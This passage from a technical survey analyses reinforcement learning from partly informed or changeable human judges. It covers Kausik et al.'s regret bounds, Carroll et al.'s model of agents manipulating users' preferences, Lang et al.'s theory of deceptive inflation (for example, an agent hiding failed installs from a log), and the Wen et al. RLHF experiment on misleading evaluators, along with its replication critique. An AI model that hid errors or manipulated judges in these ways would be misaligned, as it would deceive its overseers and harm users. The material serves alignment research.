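The bound leaves out κ, the inverse of the link function's smallest slope. κ appears in the proof for POR-UCBVI, a related algorithm that adds exploration bonuses to its estimates instead of searching through sets of models. With a logistic link and rewards between −5 and 5, κ is about 150 for numeric feedback. In duels, where reward differences can reach 10, κ is about 22,000.

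### The combination lock

How often the judge gives feedback can matter more than which algorithm the learner uses. Kausik and colleagues show this with a combination lock. Suppose the lock has six digits with ten options each, giving a million combinations. When the agent enters a digit, it hears a click with probability q if every digit so far is correct, and no click otherwise. The judge's inner state is the sequence entered so far. The lock is a simplified version of tasks like writing a proof, where a correct line is useful only if the lines before it are correct.

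With feedback at every digit, the agent can try each option for the first digit until it hears a click, then move on to the second. If q is 1/2, ten attempts per option are nearly always enough, so the whole lock takes at most about 600 attempts. With feedback only after the last digit, the agent has to search complete combinations, which takes about 1.5 million attempts on average.

Kausik and colleagues measure this difference with a new version of the eluder dimension, which describes how hard a step is to learn once the learner's predictions for the earlier steps are nearly right. With feedback at every digit, the dimension is 10, because an agent that knows the first five digits has only ten options left to test. With feedback only at the end, the dimension is at least 999,998, and no algorithm can have regret below the order of √(10^6 · T), or 1,000√T, because each combination is like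 a separate slot machine.

To benefit from the clicks, they use GOLF, an existing algorithm that takes the whole history as its state. GOLF doesn't learn separate models of the world and the judge. It estimates the total future reward of each action after each history, and requires its estimates at consecutive steps to be consistent with each other. If D is the new dimension and d_C is now the logarithm of the number of candidate estimates, the regret is of order

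pH√(D · d_C · T).

For the six-digit lock, this is about 420√T, which is not much lower than 1,000√T given that both figures omit constants. But the gap grows quickly with the number of digits. For twelve digits, the bound with feedback at every step is about 2,400√T, while the minimum with feedback at the end is of order 1,000,000√T.

POR-UCRL's bound does not show the same saving, because it treats each digit's reward as a separate problem, and the sixth digit has a million possible reward functions. Kausik and colleagues conclude that POR-UCRL is exponentially worse than the ideal solution, but they prove this only for its bound. The algorithm itself would probably do well on this lock. Once it has found the first digit, any plan that starts with a different digit gives up a guaranteed reward, so the most optimistic plan keeps that digit and varies the next one.

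In practice, they recommend using a single neural network to estimate future rewards at every step, instead of a separate one for each step. A shared network can apply what it learned about the early digits to the later ones.

### When feedback at the end is enough

Language-model developers usually collect one judgment of a complete answer, so it matters whether the lock is typical. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that feedback at the end often costs little. Their condition is that one fixed mixture of data can cover the situations that any policy might reach. They measure this with a *coverability* coefficient C, which is small when the mixture gives reasonable weight to everything a policy visits. The number of runs needed is then of order

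C · d · H³/ε²,

where d measures how complicated the possible reward and value functions are. This is only about H times as many as with feedback at every step. They prove a similar bound for comparisons from a Bradley–Terry judge, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also argues that feedback on outcomes is not inherently harder to learn from than feedback on each step.

The lock does not contradict this. If the whole history counts as the state, each of the million combinations leads to a different state, so C is a million. But Chen and colleagues also find a two-step task in which feedback only at the end is much worse, even though the judge has no changing inner state. The reward in this task depends on d unknown numbers. With feedback at both steps, an algorithm needs about d²/ε² runs, while with feedback only at the end, every algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially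 with d.

A more detailed score can partly make up for arriving only at the end of an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn from multi-level scores that a judge gives after each episode. They point out that such scores can reflect rewards that depend on the history. If the final score were the number of correct digits before the agent's first mistake, the lock would be about as easy as with clicks.

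### Why wins are a bad reward for a pair of policies

POR-UCRL and GOLF learn from numeric feedback. A learner could use such an algorithm for duels by treating the two policies as a single agent acting in two copies of the world, and the judge's comparison as feedback on the pair. The pair's return is then the first policy's return minus the second's, and the algorithm tries to maximize this difference.

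The three policies in the earlier dueling example have returns of 3, 2 and 0. Running the best policy against itself gives a difference of 0, while running it against the worst gives a difference of 3. The algorithm will settle on running the best policy against the worst, which adds 1.5 to the dueling regret every time.

Kausik and colleagues prove that this always happens, unless all policies are equally good. Let V* and V_min be the values of the best and worst policies, and V₁ and V₂ the values of the two policies in a duel.

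1. The largest possible difference is V* − V_min, so the algorithm's shortfall in one duel is (V* − V_min) − (V₁ − V₂).
2. Rearranging gives (V* − V₁) + (V₂ − V_min). Neither part can be negative.
3. If the algorithm works as intended, its total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of duels T. Each part must then do so as well. On average, V₁ approaches V* and V₂ approaches V_min.
4. The dueling regret per duel, V* − (V₁ + V₂)/2, therefore approaches (V* − V_min)/2 and never shrinks to zero.

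A better numeric algorithm only makes this failure happen sooner. The preference-to-reward interface avoids the problem by comparing everything with a fixed trajectory, but dueling regret keeps growing if the learner has to keep running a mediocre policy as the opponent.

### The repaired algorithm

The solution uses the numeric algorithm's uncertainty but not its goal. Kausik and colleagues generalise the method from Dueling RL, which takes the policies that could still be the best and duels the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. Instead of a set of plausible feature weights, the learner now keeps every model of the world and the judge that fits the past duels well enough. A policy remains a candidate if it is the best under at least one of those models. This works with any optimistic algorithm whose estimates meet certain accuracy conditions. As in Dueling RL, it works because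 a bad policy can appear only in a duel from which the learner can still learn a lot.

With POR-UCRL's sets of models, the dueling regret has the same order as the regret from numeric feedback. Kausik and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension, which measures how hard the reward functions are to learn, is at most about nine times as large when those functions apply to pairs of histories. The part of the bound that comes from the judge therefore grows by a factor of about three.

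This method needs access to the set of plausible models, so it cannot be added to just any existing algorithm. Most deep reinforcement learning systems don't keep such a set.

### What the guarantees assume

The general model allows random moods, but the guarantees assume that the same visible history always puts the judge in the same reward-state. This rules out a judge who happens to be tired that day. Suppose a joke delights the judge a quarter of the time, for a reward of 6, and otherwise irritates the judge, for a reward of −1. Its average reward is 0.75, which is better than a plain reply worth 0. But a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the joke only 45 percent of the time, so a learner that inverts the link function would value it at −0.20. More data would not correct this error, which is the same as in the grant example except that the hidden context is the judge's mood instead of the student's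 income.

The model also assumes that the judge starts each run in a duel afresh, with a separate reward-state that depends only on that run. But someone who has just read a long, irritating answer probably doesn't read the next one with an open mind. Showing the answers in random order would keep this from always favouring the same side, but it would not make the assumption true.

More fundamentally, the theory requires designers to know enough about the judge in advance to give the learner a limited class of functions that contains the true one. If they know nothing about how the judge's moods develop, they have to allow every function of the history. In the ten-step example, the eluder dimension is then about 10 trillion and the bound is useless.

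This is easier if the judge is a program. *RLAF* (2025) derives preferences from an automaton with a finite number of states, each of which depends only on the previous state and the latest event. In a version for partly hidden environments, the reward model receives the part of the automaton's state that the learner can see and a confidence level for the rest.

The visible state is also a problem for language models, because Kausik and colleagues take it to be the text so far, which makes S astronomically large. This may not matter within one answer, where adding a word changes the text in a known way and the first term of the bound drops out. But in a conversation, the learner also has to predict the user's replies. Kausik and colleagues extend their results to more general models of the world, but the extensions need further assumptions.

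POR-UCRL has to search over all history-dependent policies. With 2 actions and 10 trillion histories, there are about 2 to the power of 10 trillion of them. The bonuses in POR-UCBVI are easier to compute for some reward functions, such as linear ones, but POR-UCBVI still has to search over policies. Kausik and colleagues describe their aim as largely theoretical and hope that others will develop practical versions.

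### Gaining reward by changing the judge

An agent in this model can get more reward by doing better work or by putting the judge in a state where they are easier to please, and the model does not distinguish between the two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a similar model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They assume that the judge's possible reward functions, and how these change, are already known, so the remaining question is what the agent should maximise.

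In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so the first one earns −100. But it also makes him a believer, and each further theory earns +100 while he remains one. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him a theory at every step breaks even after two steps and gains 800 over ten.

This is a serious objection to treating low regret as a measure of alignment. Any algorithm whose average regret goes to zero must approach the best return, and the only way to get the best return over ten steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A regret guarantee for POR-UCRL in Bob's world would therefore guarantee that it learns to manipulate him. Recording Bob's beliefs in the state would make the problem easier to learn, but it would not help decide whose judgment should count.

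Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a judge with two possible reward functions, where the agent can permanently change the judge from one to the other. If the agent can earn a higher average reward after the change than the best it can earn without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period causes the change.

An agent that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because it would count the initial loss of 100 and none of the later gains. But short planning can cause other problems. In another example, clickbait gives a user more immediate satisfaction but then reduces their trust in the recommendations. The one-step agent always chooses it, while an agent that plans further ahead avoids it.

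The timing of feedback also matters. Scoring each step as it happens reflects what the judge wanted at that step, while comparing finished runs reflects only the judge's final state, after the agent has had its full effect. Carroll and colleagues regard the usual RLHF for language models as close to the second case. In Bob's world, comparing finished runs would let the agent gain from influencing him even in a single step, because only the converted Bob would do the scoring.

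They compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The judge at each step | Rewards changes that make the judge easier to please |
| Final reward | The judge at the end | Ignores objections the judge had earlier |
| Initial reward | The judge at the start | Can prevent the judge from changing their mind |
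| Natural shifts | The judge as they would have developed without the agent | Cannot aim for improvement beyond that, and can still cause unwanted changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The judge at each step, but the agent must not alter how the judge develops | May leave the agent with little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The judge at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the agent less capable |
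| Privileged reward | The judge in one chosen state | Someone has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the judge could reach | Often allows only inaction |

An agent can still have a reason to influence the judge under the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his initial wishes pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he scores every step at −10 once he has become one.

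One reply is that people sometimes want a system to influence them. A good tutor changes what a student finds interesting, and a therapy chatbot that never changed its user's state of mind would be pointless. Carroll and colleagues agree, and point out that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. We therefore may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone whether the agent is helping or manipulating.

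Designers could also use Kausik and colleagues' model to correct the judge's feedback instead of treating good moods as a goal. If a judge becomes irritable after a breakdown, the learner could estimate how the judge would have scored the next action when calm, and maximise that score. This form of privileged reward seems reasonable for temporary moods, where most people would agree that the calm judgment is better. But the learner would need feedback on similar actions from a calm judge, and which state to choose is much less clear when the agent changes somebody's beliefs or ambitions.

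The most cautious of the eight objectives, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the judge considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one where no alternative is better for some version of the judge without being worse for another. For Bob, the only allowed policy is to do nothing, since the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. This is right for Bob, but the same rule would stop a tutor from teaching anything that the student initially disliked and later valued.

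## A judge who sees only the log: when looking good replaces doing well

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that learned to fake a grasp. The hand moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a real grasp on video. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

These judges knew what they wanted and, unlike Bob with his conspiracy theories, never changed their minds, but they couldn't see whether the hand was touching the object. The white lines helped because the researchers had noticed the fake grasp and could add the missing information to the picture. Lang and colleagues analyse what an agent learns when nobody corrects for what the judge can't see.

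### Reading a silent log

In their main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the judge sees only a log of the results. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which adds 1 to the return. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5.

The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. A success still appears in the log, but a failure does not. The judge dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

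A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA is therefore ambiguous. The agent may have stopped, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. The judge's *belief* is a probability distribution over the trajectories that could have produced the log. Here it comes down to one number, the probability h that the agent hid a failure. The return that the judge expects after seeing this log is

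1 − h(5 + r).

More generally, let O(τ) be what the judge sees of a trajectory τ, and let B(τ′ | O(τ)) be the probability the judge then gives to each trajectory τ′. The return as it appears to the judge is

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | O(τ)) · G(τ′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′. The belief can be any distribution, whether or not the judge reached it sensibly. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge otherwise behaves like a Bradley–Terry judge, so the log-odds of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B are β times G_obs(A) − G_obs(B).

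A standard learner treats the log-odds as a measure of the difference in true returns, as if the judge had seen everything, so it learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs, and the average true return J. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also concludes that standard RLHF learns G_obs.

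The derivation assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same log. If the log is partly random, the judge's choice probabilities are averages over several possible logs, and inverting the logistic curve no longer gives the average apparent return. The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which finds a policy that maximises the reward implied by the judge's choices, since that reward is also based on what the judge saw.

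### When hiding errors pays

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the extra penalty r is 1. The agent has three options after installing the drivers:

| Option | True average return | Apparent return if h = 0.5 | Apparent return if h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

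The best policy is to install CUDA and log any errors. A judge who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a successful installation or a hidden failure teaches the agent to hide errors. The agent learns the best policy if the judge is 90 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

The two ways of installing CUDA differ only when the installation fails. A visible failure has an apparent return of −4, and a hidden one has an apparent return of 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding therefore looks better whenever

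h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is about 0.83. A judge who is 80 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure would still reward the agent for hiding it, because a visible failure looks even worse. If the judge dislikes hidden failures more, the threshold is lower. With r = 5, it is 0.5. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold.

However, suspicion doesn't always lead to the right policy. If CUDA installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. With h = 0.5, it learns to try the installation and hide the errors. With h = 0.9, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4, because the judge assumes that the silent log probably hides a failed installation. The agent therefore learns to attempt the installation with full logging, for an average return of −2.5, just to show that it isn't hiding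 anything.

However suspicious the judge is, the agent won't learn to stop if the chance of success is above zero but below one in three. Trying the installation with errors hidden always looks better to the judge than stopping, because it either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe these failures using two kinds of error. A trajectory's *overestimation error* is how far its apparent return exceeds its true return, and its *underestimation error* is how far its apparent return falls short. Each is zero if the apparent return isn't wrong in that direction. A policy's average errors are taken over the trajectories it produces.

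When CUDA succeeds half the time and h is 0.5, a hidden failure has a true return of −5 and an apparent return of −2, so its overestimation error is 3. Because the policy that hides errors fails half the time, its average overestimation error is 1.5. When h is 0.9, stopping after the drivers has a true return of 1 and an apparent return of −4.4, so its underestimation error is 5.4.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it has both a higher average overestimation error, meaning the judge overrates it more, and a higher apparent return, J_obs. Intent is not required, because Lang and colleagues rely on a definition of deception that requires only that a system systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

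A policy shows *overjustification* relative to a reference policy if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return J. Informing the judge is usually good, but here the agent gives up too much return to do it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time for the advisor to discuss what to do next.

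Their main theorem compares a policy that is optimal only for J_obs with one that is optimal only for the true objective J. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof is short:

1. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory. The overestimation error minus the underestimation error therefore always equals G_obs − G.
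2. Averaging over a policy's trajectories, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J.
3. Switching from the truly optimal policy to the J_obs-optimal one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference between the two average errors must increase.
4. This can happen only if the average overestimation error rises, the average underestimation error falls, or both. A rise in overestimation comes with a higher J_obs, so it counts as deceptive inflation. A fall in underestimation comes with a lower J, so it counts as overjustification.

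The theorem classifies failures but doesn't measure how large or common they are. It can hold for any belief and any environment because it is close to an accounting identity. A large overestimation error also doesn't prove that an agent chose badly. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the best available action looks better than it is, and the agent correctly chooses it.

An agent can also have a reason to mislead the judge about events it didn't cause. In another of their examples, chance decides whether a run starts well or badly, and the judge can't tell which from the first observation. The agent may turn down a real reward because collecting it would reveal a bad start, or accept a loss to reveal a good one.

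### Paying to prove a success

In the other installation example, the log can hide a success instead of a failure. The agent installs Python and can then install or skip NumPy, a package for numerical computing. Compared with skipping, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1. The default log reports only errors. The agent can choose a verbose setting that also records success, but the judge dislikes reading the long log, and this reduces the value of a success by r.

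If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the judge believes with probability t that the agent installed it successfully, and otherwise that the agent skipped it. The returns below are relative to skipping, with a success rate of one half and r = 1:

| Option | True average return | Apparent return if t = 0.9 | Apparent return if t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
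| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting judge gives the agent credit for an installation it never attempted, so it learns to skip NumPy. The sceptical judge teaches it to use the verbose log. If p is the chance of success, the switch comes at

t = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5,

which is 0.3 in this case.

The judge never prefers the best option, installing with the default log, at any level of trust. Skipping always looks better because a successful default installation leaves the same log as skipping, while a failed one shows up in the log. Scepticism is the smaller mistake here, since it loses 0.5 compared with the best policy, while trust loses 2.

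Skipping NumPy is a clear case of deceptive inflation, but when t is 0.9 it also meets the definition of overjustification. The judge sometimes underestimates an agent that installs NumPy quietly, but never one that skips it, so skipping lowers both the underestimation error and the true return. The label seems odd because the agent has told the judge nothing, but the definition covers more than the PhD student's kind of mistake.

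Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds in simulations with a success rate of one half. They fitted a reward to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated judge with a given belief, computed the best policy for that reward, and repeated this for many beliefs and penalties. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour switched exactly where they had predicted. In the NumPy example, it matched their predictions in all but four cases, where they had predicted that the agent would skip the installation but it used the verbose log.

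The exceptions probably come from the type of reward the simulation used. The theory lets the learner give each complete run any score, but the simulated learner had to score a run by adding up a fixed reward for each state. Such rewards can reproduce the apparent returns exactly in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy example, because there a silent log after installing Python earns a bonus that has to disappear if NumPy then visibly fails. The closest approximation makes skipping look less attractive than the theory assumes, which would produce errors in the same direction as all four exceptions.

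These simulations check the algebra, but they provide no evidence about how people interpret logs because the simulated judge followed the assumed formula.

### What a better judge could fix

The problem disappears if the judge is an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs then equals J for every policy. For example, a judge who knows that the agent always hides its errors takes a silent log as proof of failure, so h is 1. In the first table, the apparent return of hiding errors is then 3, which is its true return. A judge who knows that the agent always stops after the drivers has h = 0, and also values that policy correctly. Individual logs may still mislead an ideal judge, but the judge's errors cancel out on average.

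This requires the judge to know how the environment works and to update their beliefs whenever the policy changes. In ordinary training, people judge the behaviour of earlier policies, and the learner then optimises against a reward model that stays fixed until new labels arrive. Collecting comparisons throughout training could help if the judges learn that silent logs often hide failures. But someone has to discover the failures first, and Lang and colleagues consider their ideal judge unrealistic.

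If the judge doesn't know the policy, the observations can be so poor that no answers to the comparisons would help a standard learner. Lang and colleagues prove this with a small example, which could describe a repair robot. Doing nothing is worth 0 and a quick repair is worth 1. A thorough repair is worth 3 if it works, but 10 percent of the time it fails and leaves the machine broken, so it is worth 2.7 on average. The judge can see whether the machine runs, but not how well the robot repaired it.

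The learner has to give both kinds of repair the same reward because they look identical in the log. If this reward is higher than the reward for a broken machine, the robot will choose the quick repair, which never fails. If it is lower, the robot will do nothing. The thorough repair is the best choice, but no answers from the judge would lead the robot to prefer it.

### Judges with three minutes

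Judges can also miss things because they don't have time to look. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) treats this as the same problem, where J_obs − J is the evaluation error of a judge who can't assess the whole trajectory.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with such judges, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

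The researchers then recruited people to evaluate the models from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators assessed both versions on 250 questions from each task, without knowing which version they were looking at, and earned more for correct judgments.

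The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on general comparisons between chatbots and the other on judgments of similar reading answers. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
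|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than they would have done by guessing.

Lang and colleagues' identity gives a rough way to separate the two kinds of error in these results. Suppose a correct answer has a return of 1 and a wrong one 0, and treat the judge's approval as the apparent return. The rise in approval minus any rise in correctness then equals the change in overestimation minus the change in underestimation. The judges' error rate is overestimation plus underestimation. If correctness stayed exactly the same, overestimation on the programming task rose by about 14 points and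 underestimation didn't change. With the general reward on the reading task, overestimation rose by about 8 points and underestimation fell by 1.

Both cases fit the definition of deceptive inflation when compared with the model before training. The result for the task-specific reward was less clear, because overestimation rose by about 11 points but underestimation also rose by about 5. The judges therefore became worse at recognising correct answers as well as wrong ones.

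Laziness doesn't explain the decline, since the reading judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of judges, depending on the setting. The increase was statistically significant in every setting, but only barely for programming (p = 0.049, with ten judges).

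Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers, using the known solutions as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it did with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning.

Unlike in the theorem, the timed judges in the experiment didn't provide the training reward. In the programming task, for example, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. The experiment therefore tests whether a model that learns to satisfy an imperfect substitute for people also becomes better at satisfying people when the model is wrong.

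### A failed replication

The reading results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran part of the training and noticed that the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98 percent of the time. They found in the code that the reward models never received the passage and that the model being trained received only the beginning of it. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question.

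A model in this position can hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't detect whether it has. Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed around 50 in the original experiment.

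They then kept the newer model and the reasoning but removed the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text mattered a lot. But in their rerun of the original setup, the reward had risen while accuracy fell, and that didn't happen here. This doesn't fit their claim that the missing text alone caused that pattern. The older model or some other detail of the setup must have contributed.

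*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also say widely used training software often cuts off long inputs, and developers with less computing power than the leading companies may still have this problem.

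The reply has some merit as a defence of the mechanism. A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a judge who sees only the log, because the apparent return can't depend directly on whether the answer is right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the passage to the reward model, accuracy improved, as the theory would predict. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF, and most developers would presumably give the reward model the text it needs. The model being trained also lacked most of the passage, whereas the agent in Lang and colleagues' theory sees everything.

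The critique does less to weaken the programming result. About 30 percent of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect. They didn't retrain the programming model, test the task-specific reading reward or repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often standard training leads to misleading behavior.

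### Judging advice before the outcome

An experiment on shopping advice matches the theory more closely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained assistants to help customers choose among three products. The assistant could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to rely on what the assistant told them. A larger language model played the customers, and its comparisons of the service they received from different assistants became the training data.

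The true return was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product they bought didn't meet their requirement, and up to 1 if it did, with a lower score if they paid more than necessary. When the simulated customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training while the true return fell below zero. The same divergence appeared when the researchers trained assistants to recommend restaurants and courses.

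The researchers then let the simulated customers see the outcome of their purchase before giving feedback. Satisfaction and the true return now rose together. A model predicted these outcomes without seeing the conversation, so an assistant couldn't improve its score by making the customer more optimistic. Like the white lines in the robot video, seeing the outcome gives the judge some of the missing information. Liang and colleagues also report that, in an online study with real users, assistants trained this way led to better purchases and higher satisfaction than those trained on immediate feedback.

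*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same measure of true return to study which kinds of misleading statement are most harmful. After RLHF, technically true but misleading statements became more harmful to customers' decisions, while vague wording became less harmful.

In the shopping experiment, as in the theorem, the agent knows the facts, the judge doesn't, and the judge's comparisons determine the reward. However, the judge in training was a language model, which may be easier or harder to mislead than a person. The assistant also wrote the text that the judge relied on, a case that Lang and colleagues exclude by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Their installation agent can therefore suppress an error message but cannot write a false one.

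## What a partly informed judge's comparisons can reveal

The standard learner fails with a partly informed judge because it treats every choice as a judgment of what the agent actually did. A learner that also had information about what the judge saw and believed could interpret the same choices differently. For example, if the judge prefers a silent log because it suggests that an installation succeeded, this learner could reward successful installations instead of silent logs.

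Lang and colleagues show that in some environments such a learner could use unlimited comparisons to determine the return function up to a constant, just as it could if the judge saw everything. In others, even unlimited comparisons would fit more than one return function, and these would have different best policies.

### The ambiguity theorem

The theorem uses two matrices. The first, Γ, has a row for each trajectory and a column for each state. Each entry counts how often that trajectory visits that state, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor. Multiplying Γ by the list of rewards gives the return of every trajectory. The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

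The second matrix, B, turns returns into apparent returns. It has a row for each log the judge might see and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the judge assigns to that trajectory after seeing that log, so every row adds up to 1. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that average to zero under the judge's belief for every log.

The ambiguity is the overlap of these two sets, ker B ∩ im Γ. The theorem says that a return function G̃ fits all the judge's choices exactly when

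G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function, G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant.

The proof uses the fact that the log-odds of the judge's choices determine the differences between apparent returns. Two return functions therefore produce the same choices exactly when their apparent returns differ by the same constant c for every log. After subtracting c, the remaining difference averages to zero for every log, so it is in ker B. Both return functions come from rewards for states, so their difference does too and is therefore in im Γ.

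If the judge sees everything, each log corresponds to one trajectory, so ker B contains only zero and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for a fully informed judge. Potential shaping is less of a problem than this new ambiguity because it changes the rewards without changing the ranking of policies. The new ambiguity affects the returns, so it can change which policy is best.

### Two repairs that look the same

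In the repair robot example from the last section, suppose the judge, who cannot tell a quick repair from a successful thorough one, thinks the two are equally likely. A running machine then has an apparent return of 2.

| Outcome | True return | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repair | 1 | 11 | −9 |
| Successful thorough repair | 3 | −7 | 13 |
| Broken machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
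| Running machine, as the judge sees it | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The alternatives add 10 to one repair and take 10 from the other. In all three columns, the judge prefers a running machine to a broken one with probability 0.88, so no number of comparisons can show which column is right. The second alternative still favours the thorough repair, but the first makes the quick repair look best. A robot that chose the quick repair would earn 1 on average instead of 2.7.

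If the judge thinks one repair is more likely than the other, the changes to their returns have to be unequal too. For a judge who is 80 percent sure that the repair was quick, adding 10 to the quick repair's return has to be offset by taking 40 from the thorough one's. A second judge with these beliefs and the same values as the first would solve the problem. This judge values a running machine at 1.4, and only returns of 1 for the quick repair and 3 for the thorough one fit both judges.

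Unreliable information can also be enough. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two options are worth −1 and 2, and the judge receives a report that identifies the right one two-thirds of the time. The judge therefore estimates a return of 0 after one report and 1 after the other. A learner that knows how unreliable the reports are can multiply this difference by 3 to get the true difference, even if it doesn't know which report the judge received. Averaged over the possible reports, the judge prefers the better option 58 percent of the time, which a standard learner would take to mean a difference of only 0.31 instead of 3.

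How long a robot stays out of sight can also help reveal the value of what it did there. Suppose it enters one of two rooms, equally often, and at each step has an 80 percent chance of leaving if it is in the first room and a 20 percent chance if it is in the second. A judge who knows this will think that a one-step absence probably means the first room, while a two-step absence is equally likely to mean either. Because the judge weights the rooms differently in the two cases, comparisons involving both reveal the value of each room, although the judge never sees inside.

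### Why NumPy is solvable and CUDA is not

In the NumPy example, only two trajectories look alike to the judge. The agent either installs Python and stops, or installs Python and then quietly installs NumPy as well. A change that the judge's choices cannot reveal would have to raise the return of one and lower the return of the other. But the returns have to come from rewards for states, and this links the value of stopping to trajectories that the judge can identify:

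1. The judge compares an agent that stops immediately with one that tries to install NumPy without Python and visibly fails. The log-odds show that a failure costs 1.
2. The judge also evaluates an agent that installs Python and then visibly fails to install NumPy. Stopping after Python avoids the failure, so its return must be higher by 1.
3. The apparent return of the silent log is higher than the return from stopping by 5t, where t is the judge's trust that a silent log means a quiet success. Dividing by t gives the value of a quiet success, which is 5.

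If t is 0.9, the difference in the last step is 4.5, and if t is 0.1, it is 0.5. Both give the same answer, so the learner can use a trusting judge or a sceptical one, as long as it knows t and t isn't zero.

The second step assumes that a failure is equally bad whenever it happens. This would not be true for a judge with moods, like those Kausik and colleagues study. Suppose the judge minds a failure twice as much after a promising start. The learner then underestimates the value of stopping by 1. If t is 0.1, the learner has to value a quiet success at 14 to explain the judge's choices.

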